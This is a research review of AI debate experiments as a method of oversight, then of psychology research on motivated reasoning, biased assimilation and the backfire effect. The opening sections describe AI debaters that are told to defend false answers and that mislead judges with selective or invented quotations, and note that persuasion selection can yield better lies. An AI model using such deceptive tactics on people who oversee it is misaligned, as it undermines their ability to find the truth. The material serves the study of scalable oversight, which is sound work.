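|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| People (2023) | GPT-4 | – | 80 | 78 |
| People (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

People judged better than the model did in every condition. With human judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was significant both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the debaters (p = 0.048). This advantage is better supported than the 28-point gain over judging without help, which is approximate because the 60% baseline comes from a separate set of 24 questions. In several smaller, earlier experiments with other questions and prompts, accuracy in debates without questioning stayed between 86% and 92%, and debate beat consultancy wherever the team tested both.

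Human judges were, if anything, underconfident. In debates without questioning, they gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Someone who can leave hard cases undecided could therefore get quite reliable answers on the rest.

Khan and colleagues found that letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Michael and colleagues had listed questioning, longer exchanges and the judge's lack of access to the story as possible reasons why their debates worked and those of Parrish and colleagues didn't. Khan and colleagues' result makes questioning the least likely of the three, at least for debates like these.

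### What verified quotations do

Both positive experiments relied on a tool that verifies quotations. In Khan and colleagues' version, a debater marks a passage as a quotation, and software searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees each passage labelled as verified or unverified and is told to trust only verified ones. A lying debater can still pick a misleading line or leave out the next one, but can't get an invented line verified. The researchers point out that without such a tool, the liar could make up a different story in which the false answer is true, and a judge who hasn't read the original couldn't tell.

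The researchers removed parts of the debate to see how much the quotations contributed, and had GPT-4-Turbo judge what remained. Compared with the full debate, the judge was less accurate when it saw arguments without verified quotations and more accurate when it saw only the quotations. For this judge, then, the debaters' prose helped the dishonest side more than the honest side.

Nobody ran the same test on people, but two findings suggest that people also rely heavily on quotations. In the one-turn experiment, extracts helped human judges, but adding arguments did not help them further. Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire for Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Much of the gain from debate may come from the opponent showing the judge a passage that a lone adviser would have hidden. If so, the experiments provide less evidence about how well people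 follow an argument than the accuracy figures suggest.

### Does persuasion favour the truth?

Khan and colleagues also studied what happens as debaters become more persuasive, which bears on whether training debaters to win would make them honest. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. They calculated Elo ratings, the measure of skill used in chess, from the win rates. GPT-4-Turbo was the main judge.

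Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the true answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is probably because selection finds better lies as well as better honest arguments. In a debate, the honest side's drafts also improve and can expose the lie, but in a consultancy no one argues against it.

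Evidence from human judges supports the same conclusion but is more limited. People judged debates less accurately with either of two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. However, the two weaker debaters produced very similar results despite a large gap in their ratings, which suggests that different things persuade people and models. A debater selected for persuading a model may not be the best at misleading a person.

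Choosing the best of sixteen drafts is also a mild form of pressure, because it can only find tricks that the model already produces fairly often, whereas training can make rare tricks common. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a later experiment that did train debaters. Another handicap for debaters arguing for false answers was that their developers had already trained them to be honest. They often conceded, even when instructed not to, and the researchers spent much effort on prompts that made this rarer.

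### Favourable conditions for a judge

Neither 84% nor 88% accuracy would have met OpenAI's target of 90%, although the judges worked under conditions in which psychologists would expect people to do well. Most importantly, the judges had no strong opinion to give up. The questions were about details of old science fiction stories, which few people care about, and in the 2023 experiment judges began with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer in 91% of debates. With priors so close to even, judges who gave all the evidence too little weight would rarely have reached a different verdict. The experiments show people forming beliefs from contested evidence, but they provide little evidence about whether people abandon beliefs they already hold. Michael and colleagues state that they did not test strong prior views or confirmation bias. Later experiments have used judges with strong views.

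The evidence was also unusually easy to weigh. A single verified line could settle many of the questions, and the judge didn't have to decide whether the source was reliable or whether two pieces of evidence were independent. When evidence is harder to weigh, it matters more how much weight the judge gives each piece. In the 2024 experiment, 26% of the wrong debate verdicts involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

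Other parts of the design removed errors that could have favoured one side. The two AI debaters were copies of one model with the same word limit, which removed most differences in style. They wrote simultaneously, so neither had the last word. The judges knew that one debater was defending a false answer and had no reason to trust either more than the other. The judges had also practised, and many had been selected in some way. An office worker settling a question about their own department would have few of these advantages.

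The information gap favours debate because it guarantees that the debaters have something useful to show. Khan and colleagues found no general benefit from debate when there was no gap, though they tested this only with AI judges. An honest debater with no decisive line to quote may end up in Barnes's position with the two pipes.

The models are also old. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo date from 2023, and much stronger models had replaced them by December 2026. It isn't obvious which way newer models would change the results. In the 2024 experiment, the honest debater used the evidence poorly in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, and a newer model should make that mistake less often. But the dishonest debaters were weak too. Michael and colleagues warn that a strong dishonest strategy may exist that even their skilled human debaters failed to find or gave up on too early.

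## How prior beliefs affect the weighing of arguments

The judges who read debates about science fiction stories began with almost no opinion, whereas someone judging whether gun control reduces crime usually begins with a strong one. Psychologists have studied people with strong opinions since the 1970s, and largely agree that people rate arguments for their own side above equally good arguments for the other. They agree much less about why, or about how far those ratings determine what people end up believing.

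### Wanting a conclusion and expecting it

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. The best-known account of it, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), distinguishes two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and tends to think harder and use the methods they consider most appropriate. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer and tends to use whichever memories, beliefs and rules are likely to produce it.

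Kunda doesn't claim that people believe whatever they like. In her account, a person with a directional goal tries to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and accepts the unwelcome conclusion if they can't. They feel objective because they don't notice that their search for reasons was one-sided. In one experiment she reviews, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. People estimating whether the witness is right usually ignore how common green cars are. Participants who had to answer as the green car company's lawyer did use that information. (They may just have been thinking harder, as Kunda admits.)

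Accuracy goals can reduce some errors. People who were told they would have to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence rather than afterwards.

People may doubt an argument because it contradicts their prior beliefs or because they don't want it to be true, and it can be hard to tell which. Smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, but they may have thought smoking fairly safe before they read it. Kunda tried to separate the two explanations with an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably held much the same beliefs about caffeine as the women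 did. If so, the women who consumed a lot of caffeine doubted the article because they didn't want it to be true.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported the classic experiment on opinionated readers in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. One study compared neighbouring states and the other compared murder rates over time, and the researchers varied which method went with which result.

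The students first saw only a study's result, then its method, criticisms of the study and replies to those criticisms. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was. They also said how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The table shows average answers in both experiments.

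| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

The top two rows show *biased assimilation*, in which people, for whatever reason, rate evidence as stronger when it agrees with what they already believe. This result replicated very well. The bottom row appears to show polarisation, since both groups reported moving further apart after reading the same mixed evidence.

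The row on self-reported change is much weaker evidence. To report a change accurately, people have to remember what they thought before, and an opponent of the death penalty may choose "more opposed" simply to express opposition. Later researchers instead measured views before and after the reading. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that used this measure found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarisation after mixed evidence is real but infrequent.

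Even a before-and-after comparison needs a control group to isolate the effect of the evidence, because people's answers can change for unrelated reasons. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence they received. Whether contrary evidence ever pushes people away from its conclusion is a separate question with its own literature.

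In the 1979 experiment, opponents of the death penalty said they had moved 0.7 points towards believing in deterrence after seeing only the result of the study that found it. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported a move of 1.0 in the opposite direction. Kunda's interpretation is that people accept unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it. The experimenters had supplied the criticisms, as the opposing debater does in a debate, so a judge who wants to dismiss an argument can usually find a reason in the transcript. The initial movement was less clear in the online repeat, where opponents of the death penalty moved by only 0.2.

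### When a surprising study deserves a lower rating

A person can give biased ratings without being biased in the ordinary sense. Suppose a doctor has good grounds for being 90% sure that a drug works. In this field, 70% of studies are sound and report the truth 95% of the time. The other 30% are flawed and report the truth only half the time, by chance. A new study reports that the drug doesn't work.

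By Bayes' rule, the doctor should now think there is a 40% chance that the study is sound. If it had reported that the drug works, the figure would have been 80%. The doctor is right to trust the surprising study less, even though the two studies would differ only in their results. The surprising result should still lower the doctor's confidence that the drug works from 90% to 67%.

A second doctor, who is only 10% sure that the drug works, should rate the same studies the other way round. Yet for both doctors, the unfavourable result multiplies the odds against the drug by 4.4. If an equally good study then reports that the drug works, both return to their original beliefs. The doctors therefore give the evidence the same weight even though they disagree about which study is better.

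The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have used this point to criticize much of the research on politically motivated reasoning. Researchers typically show Democrats and Republicans the same evidence, which favors one party or the other, and attribute any difference in their responses to what each group wants to be true. But the two groups also start with different beliefs about the facts and about which sources are reliable, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these beliefs from the effects of what each group wants to be true.

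Kunda had already conceded that much of the research she reviewed didn't rule out prior beliefs as an explanation, though she noted that the few researchers who tried to do so got similar results. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people examine arguments against their beliefs for longer and try harder to refute them. This looks like defensiveness, but a sensible person would also treat an argument that is probably wrong this way. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) argues that even polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence.

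One weakness of the Bayesian explanation, which Coppock (2019) describes in *Persuasion in Parallel*, is that Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what people believe about how evidence arises. With suitable assumptions, any change of belief can be called Bayesian, including a move away from the evidence. A judge's change of belief can therefore be consistent with Bayes' rule and still be unreasonable.

A third explanation, between these two, is that people count their prior belief twice by mistake, without wishing for either conclusion. Suppose the first doctor decides that the surprising study has a 40% chance of being sound, and then uses that 40% to work out how much the study should count. The doctor's prior belief already shaped the 40%. The surprising study now changes the odds by a factor of 2.1 instead of 4.4, while a study that fits the doctor's belief changes them by a factor of 6.1. After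 one study of each kind, the doctor's belief rises from 90% to 96%, although the evidence was balanced. A debate judge could easily make this mistake by dismissing an argument as implausible and then noting how little good evidence there is on that side.

### Does skill with numbers make it worse?

If people reason towards the conclusions they want, those who reason well might be especially good at reaching them. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, using figures that are easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with made-up numbers. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in 75% of them and in 84% of the others. A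 common error is to compare only 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

Kahan and colleagues showed people the same data, described to some as results for a skin-rash treatment and to others as results for a gun ban. In the gun version, answers were less accurate and split along political lines. The split was widest among the people who were best with numbers, which the researchers attributed to *motivated numeracy*. If this were generally true, choosing more capable judges for debates on political questions could make the verdicts more partisan.

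Replications give little support to the finding that more numerate people are more polarised. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans a similar task about immigration. They reported a motivated numeracy effect but found no extra polarisation among the most numerate. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study, did not reproduce the original finding. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that more numerate people were less biased overall, and that their attitudes skewed their reading of the evidence no more than other people's did.

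*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports the most informative test, which used a nationally representative sample of Americans and covered five contentious issues. More numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the result suited their politics. Capable judges therefore seem to have an advantage on political questions too.

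However, the simpler political effect remained. People were more accurate when the correct reading agreed with their politics, even after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. This is some of the better evidence that priors aren't the whole explanation. It isn't conclusive, because asking people what they believe about an issue may not capture all their priors, such as how much they trust studies of that kind.

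Another result makes a political motive seem less important. Across three studies with 3,000 participants, *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports that prior beliefs affected judgements of climate arguments more than party loyalty or the quality of the logic did. People relied less on their prior beliefs when the arguments appeared among partisan attacks, which should have strengthened any urge to defend their own side.

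### Prior belief against argument quality

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) compares the effects of prior belief and argument quality most directly. Participants said how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. A separate group of 49 people had compared the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

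Hedrih (2025) describes two experiments in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. In the first, participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but the difference in ratings between arguments they agreed with and arguments they disagreed with was about three times as large. Participants had stated their beliefs before rating the arguments, which might have made them think those beliefs were supposed to matter. To test this, half the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments first, and the results were much the same.

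The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. It compared good arguments with appeals to authority and with inconsistent arguments, in which some of the evidence contradicted the conclusion. Participants rated the inconsistent arguments above the appeals to authority. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning, probably because of its conclusion.

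The "three times as large" figure may overstate the problem for debate, because it compares people at opposite ends of the belief scale. A related experiment with 152 Americans, reported in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), allows a more useful comparison. Participants rated their belief in claims on a seven-point scale and the quality of arguments on a six-point scale. Each extra point of belief in a claim raised the rating of an argument for it by 0.30 and lowered the rating of an argument against it by 0.35. Good arguments scored 0.79 more than inconsistent ones and 1.45 more than appeals to authority.

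A judge whose belief is one point from neutral would rate a welcome argument about 0.65 above an equally good unwelcome one, so a good unwelcome argument would still narrowly beat an inconsistent welcome one. For a judge two points from neutral, the advantage would be 1.30, and the inconsistent welcome argument would win. For a judge at the end of the scale, it would be 1.95, and even a welcome argument that only appeals to authority would beat a good unwelcome one. This calculation is rough because it assumes that a neutral judge would rate equally good arguments on both sides the same, and because the participants never saw two opposing arguments together, as a debate judge would.

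Prior belief didn't stop people from noticing the quality of arguments. Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that the gap in ratings between good and bad arguments depended on how well an argument fitted a person's beliefs. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023), which analysed ratings by a different method, found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. A judge with strong views may therefore recognise which of two arguments for the unwelcome answer is stronger, and still rate both below a poor argument for the welcome one.

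Later work has supported the basic result. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, tested 112 Americans and found that prior belief changed ratings of arguments by at most 1.2 points, and argument quality by at most 0.68. A memory test didn't support their suspicion that people rate an argument that fits their beliefs more highly because it brings other supporting information to mind. They also point out that it isn't necessarily irrational for prior belief to affect ratings. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found the same pattern when 840 British adults rated arguments about immigration.

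### From ratings to changes of mind

Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, tried to connect how people judge arguments with how far arguments move them. They ran a survey experiment with 1,078 people in Germany. Each participant read seven arguments for and seven against one way of generating electricity, such as coal or wind, and rated how persuasive each was. The more strongly people favoured a technology at the start, the more persuasive they found the arguments for it compared with those against. People with neutral attitudes rated the two sides about equally.

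To explain how attitudes changed, Banisch and Shamon modelled a person who can accept or reject four arguments for a technology and four against it. The person's attitude, o, is the number of accepted arguments in favour minus the number against. On hearing a new argument in favour, the person accepts it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βo))

For an argument against, the sign of o is reversed. The number β measures the strength of the bias. If β is 0, the person accepts half of all new arguments, whichever side they support. After hearing all eight arguments, the average change in attitude is

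2 tanh(βo/2) − o/2

Balanced arguments pull people towards neutral when β is below 0.5 and push them towards one extreme or the other when it is above 0.5. The best-fitting value for the German data was about 0.5. It was lower for gas and biomass, and slightly higher for coal, wind and solar power, perhaps because people had been arguing about those for longer.

In Banisch and Shamon's model, when the bias strength β is 0.5, someone with an attitude of +2 accepts a new favourable argument 73% of the time and a new unfavourable one 27% of the time. On average, their attitude changes by less than 0.1. Without any bias, the model predicts that it would move a full point towards neutral. Banisch and Shamon conclude that a moderate bias describes people better than no bias.

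This is a reasonable comparison between versions of the model, but it doesn't show that people departed from Bayes' rule. An ideal Bayesian wouldn't change their belief either if the arguments on the two sides were equally strong. The "unbiased" person in the model drifts towards neutral only because they accept half of everything they hear. Since evenly balanced evidence shouldn't change a debate judge's belief, experiments in which the evidence favours one side are more revealing.

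Coppock claims that persuasion happens in parallel, meaning that people with opposed views respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. In one experiment, he and two colleagues randomly assigned some participants to read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul that called for a flat income tax. All participants then gave their opinion of a flat tax on a seven-point scale. About 1,000 people took part online, along with a second group of policy professionals such as political staff, journalists and lawyers.

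Among people who hadn't read the article, Democrats and Republicans differed on a flat tax by over one point in the online group and about 2.5 points among the professionals. In both groups, reading it moved both parties towards a flat tax by similar amounts, between half a point and a point. Coppock reports the same pattern in many experiments, although a typical effect is only about five percentage points and shrinks to between a third and a half of its original size within ten days.

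Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, reported that biased ratings of arguments lead to more extreme attitudes. Coppock accepts their evidence about ratings but not about attitudes, because participants chose which arguments to read. Supporters and opponents of gun control mostly read arguments for their own side, so both groups could have been moving towards the arguments they read.

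Coppock argues more broadly that people can be persuaded by evidence they dislike. An experimenter who asks debate judges to rate the arguments may therefore conclude that prejudice made the debate useless, even when the judges' beliefs moved towards the truth.

However, parallel movement is less reassuring for debate than for democracy, because a judge can move towards the true answer and still vote for the false one. Equal movement in points also doesn't prove that people gave the evidence equal weight, since the same change in points can correspond to different changes in log-odds at different places on the scale. And most of this research measures opinions about policies after a single message, with no reply from an opponent.

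### What a prior or a wish would do to a verdict

The evidence for biased ratings is strong, but their cause is disputed. In a debate, the cause affects how much evidence the honest side needs. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a 10% chance, and the case for the false answer has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the judge weighs both cases correctly, the case for the true answer needs a likelihood ratio above 18 to win. If the judge also gives unwelcome evidence only 0.6 of its proper weight on a log scale, the ratio has to exceed about 120. A debater who defends popular mistakes has an advantage with either judge, but a longer debate or better evidence can much more easily correct the judge who weighs evidence properly.

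Judges who have no opinion yet can also be biased by what they want to be true. Suppose the clerk thinks the bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, but wants to keep the bus route open. To win against the same false case, the honest debater would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2 if the clerk were impartial, and above 3.2 if the clerk gave unwelcome evidence 0.6 of its weight. Choosing a clerk with no stake in the route would remove this bias but would not correct a mistaken prior. To separate the effects of motives and prior beliefs, an experimenter would have to vary what judges stand to gain while keeping their prior beliefs the same, as Kunda tried to do with caffeine. Debate experiments with opinionated judges have mostly measured the combined effect.

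## Whether contrary evidence backfires

People may not only underrate an unwelcome argument but also move away from it, so that a correction strengthens the belief it targets. This is called a *backfire effect*. In the log-odds formula for a debate judge, it corresponds to a negative weight on one side's case. If this were common, debate would fail for any judge who began by favouring the false answer, because every good argument from the honest debater would make the judge more confident in that answer, and the honest debater would do best to say nothing.

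### The Iraqi weapons experiment

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the effect famous. Nyhan and Reifler tested whether a correction inside a news story changes what readers believe. In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock Associated Press article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war, warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some read a version that also reported the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had neither stockpiles of banned weapons nor a programme to make them when the United States invaded.

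All the students then rated their agreement that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them in time. Among the 97 who were not conservative, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without it and 64% with it. If about half of those conservatives saw the correction, the difference is about five people.

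Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments with 197 students the following spring. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue seemed to backfire too, as agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67% among 60 conservatives. A correction explaining that Bush had not banned stem cell research didn't backfire, but it had no significant effect on liberals, the group most likely to believe in a ban. When the researchers repeated the Iraq experiment with a shorter article and a simpler question, the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe Iraq had the weapons.

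Nyhan and Reifler suggested several reasons for this reversal. Conservatives may have cared less about Iraq by 2006, or followed the Bush administration in no longer relying on the weapons to justify the war. The change of wording is another plausible explanation. The first statement, unlike the second, included the claim that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons. A student who had just learned that there were no stockpiles to be found could reconcile this with the case for war by agreeing with that claim.

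In their paper, Nyhan and Reifler claimed only that corrections sometimes backfire. Nyhan writes in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that later accounts treated the effect as a general law, although it had appeared in only two of their five experiments. He now considers it extremely rare.

### Larger tests

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the backfire effect on many more issues. An early version of their study, reported by Poynter (2016), had 8,100 participants and covered 36 topics. The only backfire was on Iraqi weapons, and it disappeared when they phrased the correction more simply. The final version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019), covers five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, chosen to include the polarised topics on which backfire seemed most likely. They concluded that none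 of the corrections could reliably make people more wrong.

On about 80% of the issues, how far a correction moved people still depended on their ideology. In the log-odds formula, this means the weights were unequal but not negative.

The two pairs of researchers then worked together on *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020), which tested corrections during the 2016 presidential campaign, when party loyalty should have been at its strongest. The first experiment, which resembles a very short debate, used Donald Trump's claims about rising crime. Some participants read only the claims. Others also read official figures showing that crime had fallen over the long term. A third group read the claims, the figures and a reply from Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures. For a fourth group, the reply also attacked the FBI as untrustworthy.

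Participants rated the change in crime from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning a larger increase. In one of the two samples, Trump supporters averaged 4.17 after reading only Trump's claims and 3.31 after also reading the figures. The two groups that then read a reply as well averaged 3.62 and 3.65. Letting the false side answer last therefore seems to have cancelled only a little over a third of the correction's effect, though the margins of error are wide.

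When the article included the correction, the same Trump supporters rated it as less fair and had less trust in federal crime statistics, but their beliefs still moved towards the evidence. The correction didn't change anyone's opinion of Trump. In a second experiment, on the night of a televised presidential debate, a correction about unemployment changed Trump supporters' beliefs at least as much as those of Hillary Clinton's supporters.

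Guess and Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested opinions as well as factual beliefs. Besides the death penalty experiment, they ran one on gun control and one on the minimum wage. The gun control experiment, with 2,122 Americans, began about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. In the minimum-wage experiment, people who favoured a high minimum wage lowered their preferred figure by about $1.70 an hour after watching two videos against raising it, compared with similar people who watched one video on each side. People who favoured a low one raised theirs by about $0.60 after two videos in favour, though this estimate is less certain. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects went in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was too small to distinguish from zero.

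The death penalty experiment shows that a factual belief can change more easily than the opinion based on it. Switching from two studies against deterrence to two studies for it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the penalty rose by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents (a figure from the paper's later *Errata*). This is fairly good news for debate, where the judge usually decides a question of fact.

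Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues more recently found a similar result on a very divisive subject, the false claim of widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Even Trump supporters changed their views when randomly assigned to see fact-checks.

### Repeating a myth in order to deny it

All of these experiments looked for the worldview backfire effect, in which people defend a belief because it matters to them. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, distinguish it from a familiarity backfire effect, which needs no motive. A doctor who denies that a vaccine alters DNA has to mention vaccines and altered DNA together. People tend to find familiar statements truer, so a patient who later remembers the link but forgets the denial could end up believing the myth. The best-known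 evidence for this is an unpublished study in which people who read a leaflet of vaccine myths and facts had less favourable attitudes to vaccines than people who hadn't read it.

This version would pose a different problem for debate, because an honest debater has to repeat a false claim to refute it and may have to raise objections the judge hadn't thought of.

A correction should be most likely to backfire when it denies a claim the person has never heard. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 1,156 people. In one invented news report, a Tokyo football club left its star player out of an important match. In some versions, the club's chairman said this was *not* because of a failed drug test, although the report had not mentioned drugs. Participants then answered questions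 such as what had caused the event and how the club could avoid it in future. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found that such denials could backfire, but it used a single story, and the effect was not statistically significant in a follow-up with more stories.

Prike and colleagues found no backfire, whether they asked the questions immediately or a week later. In their third experiment, they chose stories that would make readers doubt the correction. For example, a reader who distrusts the chairman in one story might wonder why he brought up drugs. The evidence for backfire in this experiment was mixed.

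Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, also failed to replicate earlier reports that correcting vaccine myths backfires, either by making the myths familiar or by frightening people.

The evidence for the exception is weak, but the exception matters for debate because the judge knows that one of the debaters may be lying and could mistake an unprompted denial for an accidental admission. The honest debater can mostly avoid this problem by denying only what the opponent has already claimed.

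### How noise produces "backfirers"

Guess and Coppock acknowledge that beliefs can move in the right direction on average while a minority move the wrong way. People don't give exactly the same answer twice, even when nothing has happened in between, so we can't identify that minority just by counting those who report more belief in a myth after a correction than before it. *Test–retest reliability* measures how closely people's second answers match their first.

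Suppose a correction lowers everyone's real belief in a myth by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Each answer includes a random error, because people are unsure what number to give. The table shows how many people out of 1,000 would appear to raise their belief by two points or more, ignoring rounding and the ends of the scale.

| Typical error in one answer (standard deviation) | Apparent rises after a correction | Apparent rises with no correction |
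|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 points | 79 | 173 |
| 2.5 points | 198 | 286 |

In the middle row, a researcher would count 79 people as "backfirers", although all of them actually moved towards the truth. The researcher could detect this error from the last column, which shows that more people appear to raise their belief when they receive no correction.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They asked people to rate their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, corrected the claims for some participants, and asked everyone again three weeks later. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a yeast spread, contains meat. In the first experiment, with 388 people, an average of 12.7% of those who saw a correction raised their belief by at least two points, compared with 24.0% of those who saw none. A second experiment with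 532 people gave similar results. No claim in either experiment produced significantly more rises with a correction than without one.

Claims with lower test–retest reliability tended to show more apparent backfire, with a correlation of −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. The results gave little support to explanations based on worldview. Claims that people considered important or had believed strongly were no more likely to backfire. An earlier review by some of the same researchers also suggests a link between backfire and unreliable measurement. Of the backfire effects it found in the literature, 81% came from studies that measured belief with a single question, which is usually less reliable than combining several.

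With only 21 claims, it is hard to tell exactly what low reliability reflects. Unfamiliar claims also had the lowest reliability. Someone who has never thought about what is in Marmite may have no belief to measure, rather than a belief they report carelessly.

The account also doesn't apply directly to the Iraq experiment, which compared two separate groups and asked each person only once. Random error affects both groups alike, but small groups can still differ by chance. Such a difference is more likely to turn up if researchers examine many subgroups. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that worldview backfire effects have appeared only in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones.

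Researchers can make the same mistake in debate experiments. Some judges will switch from the right answer to the wrong one because they were near 50% and gave a slightly different number the second time. To find out how many switched because of the debate, an experimenter needs a comparison group of judges who answer twice without reading one.

### A revival, if the argument is hostile

Defenders of the backfire effect can reply that most experiments use topics chosen by researchers, which many participants may not care about. Velez and Liu (2024) addressed this in *Confronting Core Issues* by asking people which political issue mattered most to them. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, then wrote arguments against each person's position.

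In the first three of Velez and Liu's five experiments, the arguments were civil, and people didn't become more extreme. In the third, a passionate but polite rebuttal weakened people's positions by about half a point on a seven-point scale. For the fourth, with about 2,000 people, Velez and Liu told the model to write emotionally charged attacks on what each person had said. Someone who wanted free public universities read that this was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. People who read such attacks became more willing to defend their position in public and to make sacrifices for it.

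The fifth experiment compared hostile and civil arguments directly. Hostile arguments again made people more willing to bear costs, by 0.20 points, but this time not more willing to speak up. Civil arguments made people less willing to speak up and had no significant effect on their willingness to bear costs (an increase of 0.09). Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap between 0.20 and 0.09 could be due to chance. But the increase after hostile arguments appeared in both experiments, so it is probably the best current evidence that something like backfire exists.

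Velez and Liu's finding does not show that hostile arguments would make a judge vote for the wrong answer. They measured commitment to a political position, and a person can become more determined to fight for a cause without becoming more convinced of any fact. A debater who wants to win also has little reason to insult the judge's opinions. If hostility makes judges hold their views more firmly, training should discourage it, and a rule against it would be easy to enforce.

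### What a refuted claim leaves behind

If backfire is so rare, it can't be the main reason that false beliefs last. Nyhan thinks they last more because corrections often fail to reach the people who need them, and because the effects of corrections fade while politicians keep repeating the false claims. In April 2011, for example, Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the myth that he was born outside the United States. More people then believed he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level.

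Fading matters less when a judge votes at the end of a debate. It could matter to an adviser who reads a debate and makes a decision a month later, or to anyone who expects judges to learn from past debates.

A more immediate problem is the *continued influence effect*, in which people keep using a claim in their reasoning after someone has retracted or refuted it. They may know about the correction, and they usually believe the claim less than before, but some belief remains. Prike and colleagues describe two main explanations. One is that people want a complete account of what happened and why. If a correction removes the cause of an event without replacing it, a false cause may seem better than none. The other is that people store the claim and the correction separately in memory. The claim comes to mind quickly because it is familiar, while remembering that it was false takes effort and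 sometimes fails.

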